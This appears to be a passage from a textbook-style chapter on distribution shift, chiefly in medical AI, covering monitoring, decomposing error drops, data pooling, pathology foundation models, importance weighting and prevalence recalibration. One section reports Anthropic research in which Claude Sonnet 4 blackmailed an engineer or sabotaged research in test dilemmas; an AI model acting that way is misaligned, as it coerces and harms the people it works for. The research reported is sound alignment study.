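Suppose η is 1 and the deployed model differs from the guessed label on 12% of 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, it differs from the true label in 15 and from the guessed label in 11. The guesses therefore understate the error by about 4 points, and the corrected estimate is 12% + 15% − 11% = 16%. If replacing the guessed label with the true one changes whether the model counts as wrong in only six of the 100 labelled cases, the margin of error is about 5 points. Using the 100 labelled cases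 alone, it would be 7 points, and reducing it to 5 would take nearly 200 labelled cases.

Useless guesses add noise, so Zhang and colleagues set η from recent data. The best value is higher when the guessed and true labels tend to show the deployed model making errors on the same cases. When the guesses carry no information, the best value is 0 and the monitor uses only the real labels.

The monitor tracks the model's average error since deployment. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on that average exceeds an upper bound on the source error plus a tolerance chosen in advance. The bounds allow for repeated checking, so they limit false alarms over the whole period of use, which a weekly two-sample test does not. At each step, the labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same distribution, so the correction can be wrong if doctors choose which cases to label.

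Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. They allowed a generous 25% probability of a false alarm over the whole run. In one test, they gradually added noise to a classifier's input images, and its average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and a labels-only monitor at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the test. In another test, a language model began receiving questions it could not answer. Its average error passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530.

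The unlabelled cases shortened the delay by a fifth in the image test and by about an eighth in the language test. Better guesses at the labels shortened it more. In the language test, the average alarm came at step 450 when GPT-4.1 guessed the labels and at step 509 when the smallest model tested did.

In a hospital that labels one case a day, a delay of 160 steps would last more than five months. Averaging over the whole period since deployment adds to the delay, because 600 mostly good steps dilute the bad ones that follow. A hospital that suspects a problem can get an answer sooner by labelling 200 recent cases at once.

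### Dividing a drop among its causes

After measuring a drop in performance, a team needs to know how much of it came from a different mix of patients and how much from worse performance on the same kind of patient. For example, a model's patients might be 80% young and 20% old in the source data, but 40% young and 60% old in the target data. Its error rate is 5% for young patients in both, but for old patients it rises from 20% in the source to 25% in the target.

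| Mix of patients | Error rates by age | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8% |
| Target | Source | 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14% |
| Source | Target | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9% |
| Target | Target | 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 25% = 17% |

The error rises by 9 points. If we change the patient mix first, the mix accounts for 6 points (8% to 14%) and the higher error among old patients accounts for 3. If we change the error rates first, they account for 1 point (8% to 9%) and the mix accounts for 8. The answers differ by 2 points because the higher error among old patients raises the overall error more when there are more old patients. The two causes produce those 2 points jointly, so splitting them equally would be a convention.

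The order to use depends on the decision. The hospital cannot change its patients' ages, but it might bring the error among older patients back down to 20%. That would reduce the overall error from 17% to 14%, so the useful figure for this repair is 3 points, or one-third of the rise.

The method of Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, which the West Virginia and Maryland example illustrated, avoids choosing an order by comparing error rates on a shared population. If a group makes up a share p of the source and q of the target, its weight in the shared population is proportional to pq/(p + q), which is large only for groups common in both. Here the shared population is 64% young and 36% old. With the source error rates, its overall error is 10.4%, and with the target rates it is 12.2%. The 9-point rise then has three parts:

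- 2.4 points from moving from the source mix to the shared mix (8% to 10.4%)
- 1.8 points from the changed error rates (10.4% to 12.2%)
- 4.8 points from moving from the shared mix to the target mix (12.2% to 17%)

The mix therefore accounts for 7.2 points, which is between the two earlier answers. This split also depends on the choice of shared population. The method is most useful with many inputs at once, when nobody can list the groups and a classifier supplies the weights instead.

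As with Ng's house prices, the answer also depends on what the hospital records. Suppose the error is 15% for patients aged 65 to 79 and 35% for those over 80, in both the source and the target. If the over-80s rise from a quarter of the old patients to half, the error among the old rises from 20% to 25%. All 9 points would come from the change in the mix of ages. If the hospital recorded only "young" or "old", the rise among the old would look like a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

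Dividing a performance drop among its causes takes more labels than detecting it. With 200 target cases, the 17% error has a margin of about 5 points, which is small enough to show a rise from 8% if the source error is well known. But only about 120 of those patients are old, so their measured error of 25% has a margin of nearly 8 points, and the true figure could easily be 20%. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take nearly 300 old patients, or nearly 500 patients in all.

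### Causes that one outside site cannot separate

Some causes change together, and collecting more cases from the same site will not separate them. In *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators*, Zhaksylyk, Imasheva and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise tumour in small patches of breast tissue and compared two ways of guessing labels for unlabelled training images. They then retrained the best network of each type without data from the BRACS collection and tested it on BRACS. The AUC was 0.74 for one and 0.78 for the other, compared with 0.847 and 0.860 in internal tests.

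The researchers list three explanations for the drops:

- BRACS used a different scanner and staining protocol.
- Its annotators had labelled a whole range of lesions, which the study had to reduce to "tumour" or "not tumour", so borderline cases may have fallen on the other side of the line from those in the training data.
- The test had only 271 patches from 22 patients, with a different balance of tumour and normal tissue.

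The paper's methods section describes adjusting the colours of all tissue images to a common reference, but its discussion of the drop says the team did not do this. If the team did adjust the colours, staining is a less likely explanation for the drop.

Retraining without BRACS also removed 103 of the 361 labelled training patients, so the internal and external scores come from different networks. The drops are 0.107 and 0.080, and the published confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 0.11 for each. It is therefore uncertain whether there was any real drop, let alone how much each cause contributed.

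Separating the causes would require changing one at a time. Scanning the same BRACS slides on a second machine would show the effect of the scanner, because the patients, stains and labels would stay the same. Having the same pathologists relabel slides from BRACS and the training collections would show how much the labelling rules matter. Zhaksylyk and colleagues propose holding out each of at least four institutions in turn, with and without colour adjustment. Comparing the two versions would show how much the adjustment helps at each site, but the labelling rules could still differ between sites.

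## Changing the training data

The most direct remedy for data mismatch is to train on examples more like the target data. Ng warns that this is not guaranteed to work, because a team may learn exactly what data it is missing and have no way to get it.

### Reading the errors

To review 100 dev clips, as in Ng's in-car speech case, a team needs only a spreadsheet with a row for each wrongly transcribed clip and a column for each suspected cause, such as car noise, a strong accent or a faulty reference transcript. If 70 of 100 errors involve car noise, the true share is probably between 61% and 79%, so the team can safely start there. If a cause appears in only 2 of the 100, its true share could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, so the team can't rank the rare causes from a sample this small.

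Reading errors one by one works less well for tables of numbers, because each record may look normal on its own. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) compared models that predict deaths in intensive care at a hospital in Boston and one in Dresden. They plotted how the predicted risk changed with each measurement. Risk varied with heart rate in much the same way at both hospitals. But when the air a patient breathed had a lower share of oxygen, the Boston models predicted a higher risk of death and the Dresden models predicted a lower one.

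The likely reason is that Dresden recorded ordinary room air as 21% oxygen for patients who were not on a ventilator. Adding more patients from Boston would only strengthen a relation that does not hold in Dresden's records. The hospitals would do better to agree on how to record oxygen, or to leave that measurement out.

### Fine-tuning on a small target sample

Once a team knows what is missing, it can collect and label some examples from the target distribution. It rarely has enough of them to train a large model from scratch, so it usually fine-tunes its existing model, which means continuing to train it on the new examples.

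*Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial measurement units* measured how much target data fine-tuning needs. Freezing of gait is a symptom of Parkinson's disease in which people briefly feel unable to step forward. The study trained a network on motion-sensor recordings from KU Leuven in Belgium and tested it on six outside groups of patients. It then fine-tuned the network on 10 to 360 minutes of labelled recordings from those groups, and trained new networks on the same recordings alone. The table shows each method's agreement with human experts (1 is perfect) at the point where it stopped improving much.

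| Method | Labelled target data | Agreement on time spent frozen | Agreement on number of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven network, unchanged | None | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Leuven network, fine-tuned | 50 minutes | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| New network | 90 minutes | 0.71 | – |
| New network | 270 minutes | – | 0.53 |

(The study's reported gains of 30.2% and 108.9% imply the figures for the unchanged network.)

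Fine-tuning reached a slightly higher level with about half the labels for one measure and a fifth for the other. The fine-tuned averages had wide spreads (0.14 and 0.21), so some groups gained much less than others. The 50-minute figure also doesn't necessarily apply to other tasks, and 50 minutes of data from ten patients would probably improve a network more than 50 minutes from one.

Examples used for fine-tuning can no longer serve as a test, so a team with few of them should still put testing first.

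A better average can also hide worse results on some classes. *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions* (2026) compared a model from another facility with models trained on local endoscopy images. The local models found more of the examples in three classes but fewer in two clinically important ones. Their overall accuracy was 77.0%, but their balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, was only 47.3%. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy could install a local model and miss more lesions in those two classes.

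### Making the missing examples

Recording thousands of hours of speech in moving cars is expensive. Ng suggests taking clean speech from quiet rooms and adding recordings of car noise, which are easy to download:

synthetic clip = clean speech + a × car noise

The number *a* sets how loud the noise is. The transcripts of the clean speech still apply, so the noisy clips don't need new ones. For the cat app, a team could blur sharp web photos to imitate photos taken with a shaky phone.

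The synthetic data may vary much less than they seem to. Suppose the team has 1,000 hours of speech but only one hour of car noise, and repeats that hour under all the speech. A listener would not notice the repetition, because most car noise sounds alike to people. But a network trained on these data may learn to ignore only that particular noise, and could then do badly in a car that sounds different. Using 1,000 different hours of noise from only ten cars carries a similar risk, as did the 20 car designs in Ng's video-game images.

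As with the car designs, a random training-dev set would miss this problem. The team should instead keep all the noise from some cars out of training and mix it only into the training-dev clips. A much higher error on those clips would show that the team needs noise from more cars. With only one hour of noise from one car, the team can't run this check, and only real clips from other cars can reveal the problem.

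Ng also advises against giving synthetic examples any property that lets an algorithm tell them from real ones. For example, people tend to raise their voices in a noisy car, and adding noise to calm speech does not reproduce that. A team can check for such differences by training a domain classifier to tell synthetic clips from real in-car clips. Accuracy well above 50% would show that the two still differ, though possibly in ways that don't matter. The breast-ultrasound network coped with artificial noise but failed on a second dataset, which shows that a simulated change can be very different from a real one.

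Ng's teams sometimes took weeks to make synthetic data realistic enough to have a significant effect. The effort makes most sense when a team knows which condition is missing from the training data and can record many varied examples of it, as with road noise, and less sense when nobody knows why the model fails, for example at a new hospital.

### When data from other sources help

A hospital with few labelled patients can also borrow data from other hospitals. Bohlen and colleagues tested when this stops helping. They trained models to predict death, using growing numbers of Dresden patients with and without 55,832 records from Boston, and looked for the number of Dresden patients at which training on them alone gave better predictions.

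| Model | Dresden patients at the break-even point | Expected deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | About 500 | 29 |
| Sum of curves, one for each measurement | About 1,250 | 71 |
| Boosted decision trees | About 4,250 | 242 |

The Boston records helped below these numbers and did harm above them. Flexible models need more data to find a pattern, so borrowed records keep helping them at larger local sample sizes. The small number of expected deaths (5.7% of patients) shows how little local evidence a simple model needs.

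These break-even points apply to simple pooling, in which every record counts equally. Even with 4,250 Dresden patients, 93% of the training data came from Boston, so the model mostly fitted the Boston patients. Giving the Dresden patients more weight might keep the Boston records useful at larger Dresden sample sizes.

Results also depend on which hospital supplies the training data. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) trained logistic regression models on one hospital's data and tested them at another. Replacing a hospital's own training data with data from hospital 199 raised the AUC by 0.06 at hospital 73 but lowered it by 0.04 at hospital 338. Training on another hospital's data worsened results more often than it improved them.

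### When an added hospital does harm

Adding training data can harm a model's performance even when the data come from a hospital where the model will be used. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with at least 100,000 images. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second. They tested both networks on new patients from both collections, so the added data made the training set more like the test set.

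They judged each network by its worst-group accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy across four groups: patients with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals. Adding data from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (44%). When they trimmed the combined data to the size of the original collection, it fell in 51% of comparisons, so some of the benefit of a second hospital had come from having more images.

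Compton and colleagues blame the same shortcut that inflated the pooled pneumonia model's score. If a disease is common at hospital A and rare at hospital B, a network that predicts disease from the hospital is right about A's sick patients and B's healthy patients but wrong about the rest. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the patients the shortcut helps classify and fell for the others. A network that had learned more about the disease itself should not have become less accurate for either group.

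The alarm threshold may account for some of the harm. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was only 0.16, which suggests that the networks classified nearly everyone as healthy. Adding a hospital where the disease is rarer lowers the predicted risks, so more sick patients fall below the threshold even if the network ranks patients as well as before. Drops were more common when the added hospital had a smaller share of sick patients, which fits either explanation. But lower predicted risks for all patients would improve accuracy on healthy patients at both hospitals, so they don't fully explain the pattern in the 37 cases.

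The harm also depended on the disease. Adding data from a second hospital nearly always helped with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but seldom with pneumonia, even though the prevalence of both differed widely between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network relies less on clues about the hospital.

An obvious fix is to discard examples until the disease is equally common in both collections. This often helped, but the balanced network sometimes did worse than networks trained on one or both full collections. One drawback is the loss of data. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of X-rays in the MIMIC collection and 1.3% in NIH's, so making the rates equal would mean dropping about 82% of MIMIC's pneumonia cases or 82% of NIH's X-rays without pneumonia.

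Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, found that adding outside data was harmful in a more extreme case. They started with mammograms from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, where suspicious findings are rare, and added abnormal cases from two public collections, one Chinese and one made of scanned film. They tested every model on the same set of Canadian images.

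| Training data | AUC on the Canadian test images |
|---|---|
| Canadian images only | 0.737 |
| With abnormal cases from the Chinese collection | 0.644 |
| With abnormal cases from the scanned films | 0.640 |
| With both | 0.620 |

At a fixed threshold, sensitivity fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%, while specificity hardly changed. All the normal mammograms were Canadian, so any sign that an image came from elsewhere also indicated that it was abnormal, as in the early COVID-19 detectors. Although the researchers had processed all the images identically, a classifier using the same features could tell the three collections apart with an AUC of 0.9998.

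The training method probably made the drops in performance larger. Each batch of 80 images included 20 abnormal ones, regardless of source, so the thousands of outside images must have displaced most of the local abnormal ones. The researchers also trained only the last layer of a network that others had pretrained on mammograms, and training the other layers too might have given different results. The test set contained at most about 30 suspicious exams, so the exact size of the drops is uncertain, though all three were statistically significant.

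Extra sources are therefore most likely to help when local data are scarce, when each source has both sick and healthy patients in similar proportions, and when measurements and labels mean the same thing everywhere. A team can check the proportions before training. It should then train with and without each new source and compare the results on target patients, separately for the sick and the healthy.

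### Whether large-scale pretraining removes the problem

A model can learn to use one added hospital as a shortcut, but training on images from hundreds of hospitals might make any single one less useful as a clue. Pathology foundation models are a good test of this idea. They are large networks pretrained, mostly without diagnostic labels, on up to millions of slides of stained tissue. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a team trains a small classifier on the embeddings for its own task. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so the embeddings may reflect the laboratory as well as the disease.

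de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured this with 2,000 small images covering five cancer types from five centres. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours. Their robustness index adds up the neighbours of all the images:

robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

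An index above 1 means that images cluster more by cancer type than by centre. Of ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier using its embeddings identified the centre an image came from with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

The centre an image came from also influenced the classification errors. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 confused breast and colon cancer, the closest neighbours that caused the error came from the image's own centre more than 95% of the time. This would have happened about 20% of the time if the centre had no influence.

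PathoROB, a later benchmark, uses an index with a different scale. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give its formula. Let A be the number of neighbours with the same tissue class from another hospital, and B the number with a different class from the same hospital. Then

PathoROB index = A / (A + B)

This index runs from 0 to 1, and a value of 0.5 means that class and hospital have equal influence. It leaves out neighbours that match in both class and hospital, or in neither. Suppose that among 50 neighbours, 30 match in both, 5 only in class, 10 only in hospital and 5 in neither. The earlier index is (30 + 5)/(30 + 10), or 0.88, which looks close to balance. The PathoROB index is 5/(5 + 10), or 0.33, which shows more clearly that the hospital dominates.

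*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested 20 models and found scores from 0.463 to 0.877. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust. Correcting both the stain colours and the embeddings still left some loss of accuracy across hospitals.

Further training can raise the PathoROB index. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten foundation models without labels to make them less sensitive to stains and scanners. The average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Part of the benchmark uses lymph-node images from five Dutch hospitals that supplied no data for the fine-tuning. The average on that part rose from 0.52 to 0.81, so the improvement carried over to new hospitals. But the improvement varied between models, with Phikon-v2 rising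 from 0.02 to 0.70 and its predecessor, Phikon, reaching only 0.24.

Fine-tuning did not make the models lose useful information. Their average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting mutations, rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and all ten models improved.

Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not directly measure how well a diagnostic model works after a shift. Grisi and colleagues tested whether such measures predict losses in accuracy, using 20 foundation models. They trained simple classifiers on data in which tissue class and hospital were increasingly correlated, and recorded how much accuracy fell. They ranked the models by their own measure, which compares distances to neighbours instead of counting them. Models that ranked higher tended to lose less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 at hospitals in the training data and 0.64 to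 0.85 on data from new sources. The PathoROB index predicted the losses about as well at the training hospitals, so a higher index probably means less risk of a shortcut.

The index is least reliable on the Dutch images. Across the 20 models, only 10% to 46% of those images had any neighbours that counted towards the index, because nearly all the nearest neighbours matched the image in both class and hospital. Two models' scores can therefore be based on different images. With Grisi and colleagues' own measure, which covers every image, the hospital outweighed the tissue class for 9% to 99% of images, depending on the model.

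A model that encodes where an image came from can still be the better choice. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on grading prostate cancer, using nine slides from nine patients at one hospital. HistoEncoder, trained on prostate tissue, made it easiest to tell which slide an image came from, but it also graded images from new slides most accurately (59.7%). Virchow2, the most robust model on the first index, tied for last at 47.2%. Nine slides are too few for a firm ranking. All seven models scored about 20 to 27 points lower on new slides than on slides they had partly trained on.

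Results on skin tumours only loosely fit the idea that clustering by hospital does harm. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amorr and Naranjo, 2025) tested eight models on 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals. Models whose embeddings clustered by hospital tended to classify tumours less accurately. Clustering explained 43% of the variation in accuracy with a simple classifier and 35% with one that learned which parts of a slide to use. The model with the strongest clustering, PLIP, also had the lowest accuracy, but it was trained on images posted on Twitter and may just be a weaker model.

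Pretraining on more data reduces the problem but does not remove it. A team that builds on one of these models still has to make sure that hospital and diagnosis are not correlated in its own labelled data, because the hospital is easy to identify from the embeddings.

### Training on cases like the test

Collecting training data that resemble the dev set helps only to the extent that the dev set represents the target. In-car clips from drivers across the country may represent future drivers well. But when a test is meant to represent a much wider range of situations than it includes, a model can more easily do well on it without solving the underlying problem.

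*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic tested its language model Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 used such means in 22% of cases. After the researchers trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, the rate fell to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

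Training on such dilemmas did not improve the results of separate automated audits for misbehaviour in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer overall.

Training data that looked less like the test worked better. In this data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant has no unethical action to take itself. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations lowered the misbehaviour rate as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on them also did best overall on an older version of the audits. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a final step that rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

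## Reweighting and recalibrating for a known shift

A team that knows what kind of shift it faces can sometimes correct for it without collecting new training data. Under covariate shift, it can give more weight to the kinds of source examples that are more common in the target data. Under label shift, it can adjust the model's predictions to the new class frequencies. Each correction relies on one part of the distribution staying fixed, so applying the wrong one can make the predictions worse.

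### Weighting the source examples

Write p_s(x) and p_t(x) for how common an input x is in the source and in the target, and let ℓ(x, y) again be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction. Under covariate shift, P(y|x) is the same in both, so, summing over all inputs and labels,

target error = Σ p_t(x) P(y|x) ℓ(x, y)
= Σ p_s(x) P(y|x) × [p_t(x) / p_s(x)] × ℓ(x, y)

The second line is an average over the source, with each example weighted by w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x). The weighted error on unseen source examples therefore estimates the target error without target labels. This method is called importance weighting.

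Take the hospital whose patients were 80% young and 20% old in the source data but 40% young and 60% old in the target data. Young patients get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and old patients get 0.6/0.2 = 3. With source error rates of 5% and 20%, the weighted error is

0.8 × 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 3 × 20% = 14%

The true target error in that example was 17%, because the error among old patients had also risen. The weighted estimate was 3 points too low because the weights correct only for the mix of patients.

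With many inputs, nobody can list the groups, but a domain classifier can supply the weights. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of source and target examples, and let d(x) be the probability it gives that x came from the target. If that probability is accurate, Bayes' rule gives d(x) = p_t(x)/(p_s(x) + p_t(x)), and therefore

w(x) = d(x) / (1 − d(x))

An old patient gets d = 0.6/(0.2 + 0.6) = 75%, which gives the same weight of 3. If the source and target sets differ in size, the team multiplies each weight by the number of source examples divided by the number of target examples.

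When d(x) is near 1, small errors in it change the weight greatly, since a probability of 98% gives a weight of 49 and 99% gives 99. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) object in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that no theory guarantees the weights from such a classifier are correct. The method is least useful for images, where a classifier may separate source and target almost perfectly. The network that recognised hospitals with over 99.9% accuracy would give nearly every source X-ray a weight close to zero.

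### What the weights cost

Weighting makes an estimate noisier because a few examples end up counting for most of it. If each example's error has about the same variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ² Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². An unweighted average of n examples has variance σ²/n, so the weighted sample is worth

effective sample size = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

Suppose a group makes up 10% of 1,000 source cases but 91% of the target. Its 100 members each get a weight of 9.1, and the other 900 cases each get a weight of 0.1. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 8,290, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/8,290, or about 121. The margin of error on a 10% error rate grows from 1.9 percentage points to 5.3.

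A team can accept some bias to reduce this noise. Taking the square root of every weight would raise the effective sample size to 344, but the group would carry 51% of the total weight instead of 91%. Lipton and colleagues note that the biased result from equal weights may be better than a very noisy weighted one.

Reweighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the source, because there are no examples to weight. If 30% of target patients are over 80 and the source has none, the weighted error estimates the error only for the other 70%. Even if that error is exactly 10%, the overall target error could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. The hospital needs labelled data from patients over 80 to narrow the range.

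### Why weights often change large networks little

A team can also use the weights in training, by minimising (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) instead of the unweighted average loss. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that the best weights for a large sample depend on whether the model can capture P(Y|X). If the model is too simple to do so, the density ratio is best. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights move its errors to inputs that are rare in the target. If the model can capture P(Y|X), equal weights are best because weighting only adds noise.

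Large neural networks can usually fit all their training examples, so they make no training mistakes for reweighting to shift from one class to another. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. They used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect on how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. For a typical test image, 82% of the 17 weightings led to the same label. Networks with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed about as often (78%).

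The likely explanation comes from theory about simpler, linear networks. Once such a network has separated the classes, further training with the usual loss mainly makes it more confident. The examples nearest the boundary then determine where the boundary lies, regardless of how the examples are weighted.

Early stopping and L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Regularisation is an awkward fix because nobody knows how much would produce the right correction. Discarding examples from one class did change the predictions, and Byrd and Lipton suggest this as an alternative when the training set is large.

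Weights may still help some networks despite these results. In one experiment, a language model took more than 100 passes to settle, but people usually fine-tune it for three or four. Byrd and Lipton also weighted examples by class, so their evidence on covariate shift is indirect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, also found little difference in its covariate-shift tests, but its data may have been unsuitable for them.

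Later work partly explains why the effect of the weights fades. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves that reweighted and ordinary training lead to nearly the same model for very wide networks. Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute this to the usual loss function rather than the size of the network. The weights had an effect again when they used a loss that falls more slowly as the model becomes more confident in correct answers.

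Weights can still be used to measure target error. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) notes that the weighted source error is an unbiased estimate of target error for any fixed model. A team can therefore use weighted dev examples to choose between large networks, even if weighting the training examples would have changed nothing.

### Correcting predictions for a new prevalence

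Label shift allows a simpler correction that needs no retraining. The odds of a disease are its probability divided by the probability of not having it. By Bayes' rule, with π for the prevalence,

odds of disease given x = [P(x | sick) / P(x | healthy)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Under label shift, only the second bracket changes, so

target odds = source odds × [π_t / (1 − π_t)] / [π_s / (1 − π_s)]

At Mount Sinai, where the prevalence of pneumonia is 34.2%, the odds of pneumonia are 0.520. At NIH, where the prevalence is 1.2%, they are 0.0121. A model moved from Mount Sinai to NIH should therefore have its predicted odds multiplied by 0.0121/0.520, or about 0.0234. A 50% prediction has odds of 1, which become 0.0234, or a probability of about 2.3%.

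| Prediction at 34.2% prevalence | Corrected prediction at 1.2% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 99% | 70% |

A doctor who wants an alarm only when pneumonia is more likely than not would have to raise the threshold on the original predictions from 50% to 97.7%. With more than two classes, the developer multiplies each class's predicted probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

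The correction assumes that the model was calibrated on the source data, meaning that about half of its 50% predictions were correct, and likewise for every other percentage. Many networks are not calibrated. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) therefore adjusted for calibration and prevalence together in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They trained networks on 30 medical image tasks and varied the class proportions in the test data, making the most common class up to ten times as frequent as the rarest.

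Godau and colleagues' method needed only an estimate of the new prevalence and the labelled data the developers already had. On the 24 tasks with two classes, it cut the error rate by an average of 25% compared with no recalibration. It also worked when the estimated prevalence was slightly wrong. Temperature scaling, a popular method that divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, was not enough because it can make predictions more or less confident but leaves a 50% prediction at 50%. The researchers created the shifts by resampling, so the label-shift assumption held by design, but it might not hold between real hospitals.

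### Estimating the prevalence from the model's outputs

A hospital that doesn't know its new prevalence can estimate it from the share of X-rays the model flags. Both sick and healthy patients contribute to that share:

share flagged = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for the prevalence gives

π = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and 13% of X-rays flagged, the estimate is (0.13 − 0.10)/0.70, or about 4.3%. Lipton and colleagues extend this to any number of classes by using the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each class for examples of each true class. The model can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but label shift must hold, the source must include every class found in the target, and the model's outputs must differ enough between classes for the equations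 to have a single solution.

Small samples and weak models make the estimate unreliable. With 1,000 X-rays, the 4.3% estimate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, even if the sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. If both were 60%, the margin would be about 15 points, because the formula would divide the sampling error by 0.2 instead of 0.7. The estimate can also be negative, as it would be if the first model flagged only 9% of X-rays. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero.

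Another approach estimates the prevalence from the predicted probabilities. It corrects every prediction using a guess at the prevalence, averages the corrected predictions to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) applies this to Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to any options a user lists. Jev has no training prevalence for a new task, so the paper substitutes Jev's average prediction on unshifted examples.

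On five text datasets with altered class shares, the correction reduced the average gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy by 2.7 points for financial sentiment and 1.8 points for hate speech. Jev was worst calibrated on these two datasets to begin with. The effect on the other three was not statistically significant. Recalibrating with labelled examples reduced the gap far more.

### When a new scanner looks like more disease

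The share of flagged X-rays can also rise because the images have changed. Suppose a new scanner raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 13%, and nobody has pneumonia. The model again flags 13% of X-rays, so the formula again gives a prevalence of 4.3%.

| Per 10,000 X-rays | More disease | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with pneumonia | 429 | 0 |
| Correct alarms | 343 | 0 |
| False alarms | 957 | 1,300 |
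| Total alarms | 1,300 | 1,300 |

If the model had been calibrated for a prevalence of 1.2%, the correction would multiply every patient's odds by 3.7, even though the scanner had already made the predictions too high. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for label shift when the real change is a covariate shift can drastically worsen calibration. Their test for distinguishing the two shifts is one safeguard. Having radiologists read 20 randomly chosen flagged X-rays would also help. If the prevalence were 4.3%, about a quarter of flagged X-rays would show pneumonia, and the chance of finding none in 20 would be only 0.2%.

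*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) presents a correction for new scanners based on the opposite assumption. The correction matches the distribution of scores from the new scanner to that from the old one, so a score at the 90th percentile on the new scanner becomes the score at the 90th percentile on the old. It needs no labels, and 250 mammography cases were enough for good results.

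The correction was tested on a breast-cancer model whose alarm threshold had been set using data from one maker's scanner. On another maker's scanner, the model still ranked cases well, but its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 129.5%, where 100% is no better than guessing. After the correction, the sum rose to 165.1%. On two other scanners, it hardly changed.

This method assumes that the prevalence is about the same on both scanners. If cancer had become more common, the method would lower the scores until the model flagged the usual share of women, hiding the increase. The two methods therefore correct the scores in opposite directions when alarms rise, and the hospital has to find out which assumption is true before using either.

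### What recalibration repairs at a new hospital

With labels from the new site, a hospital can recalibrate without assuming that the prevalence or the images stayed the same. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers to local outcomes:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

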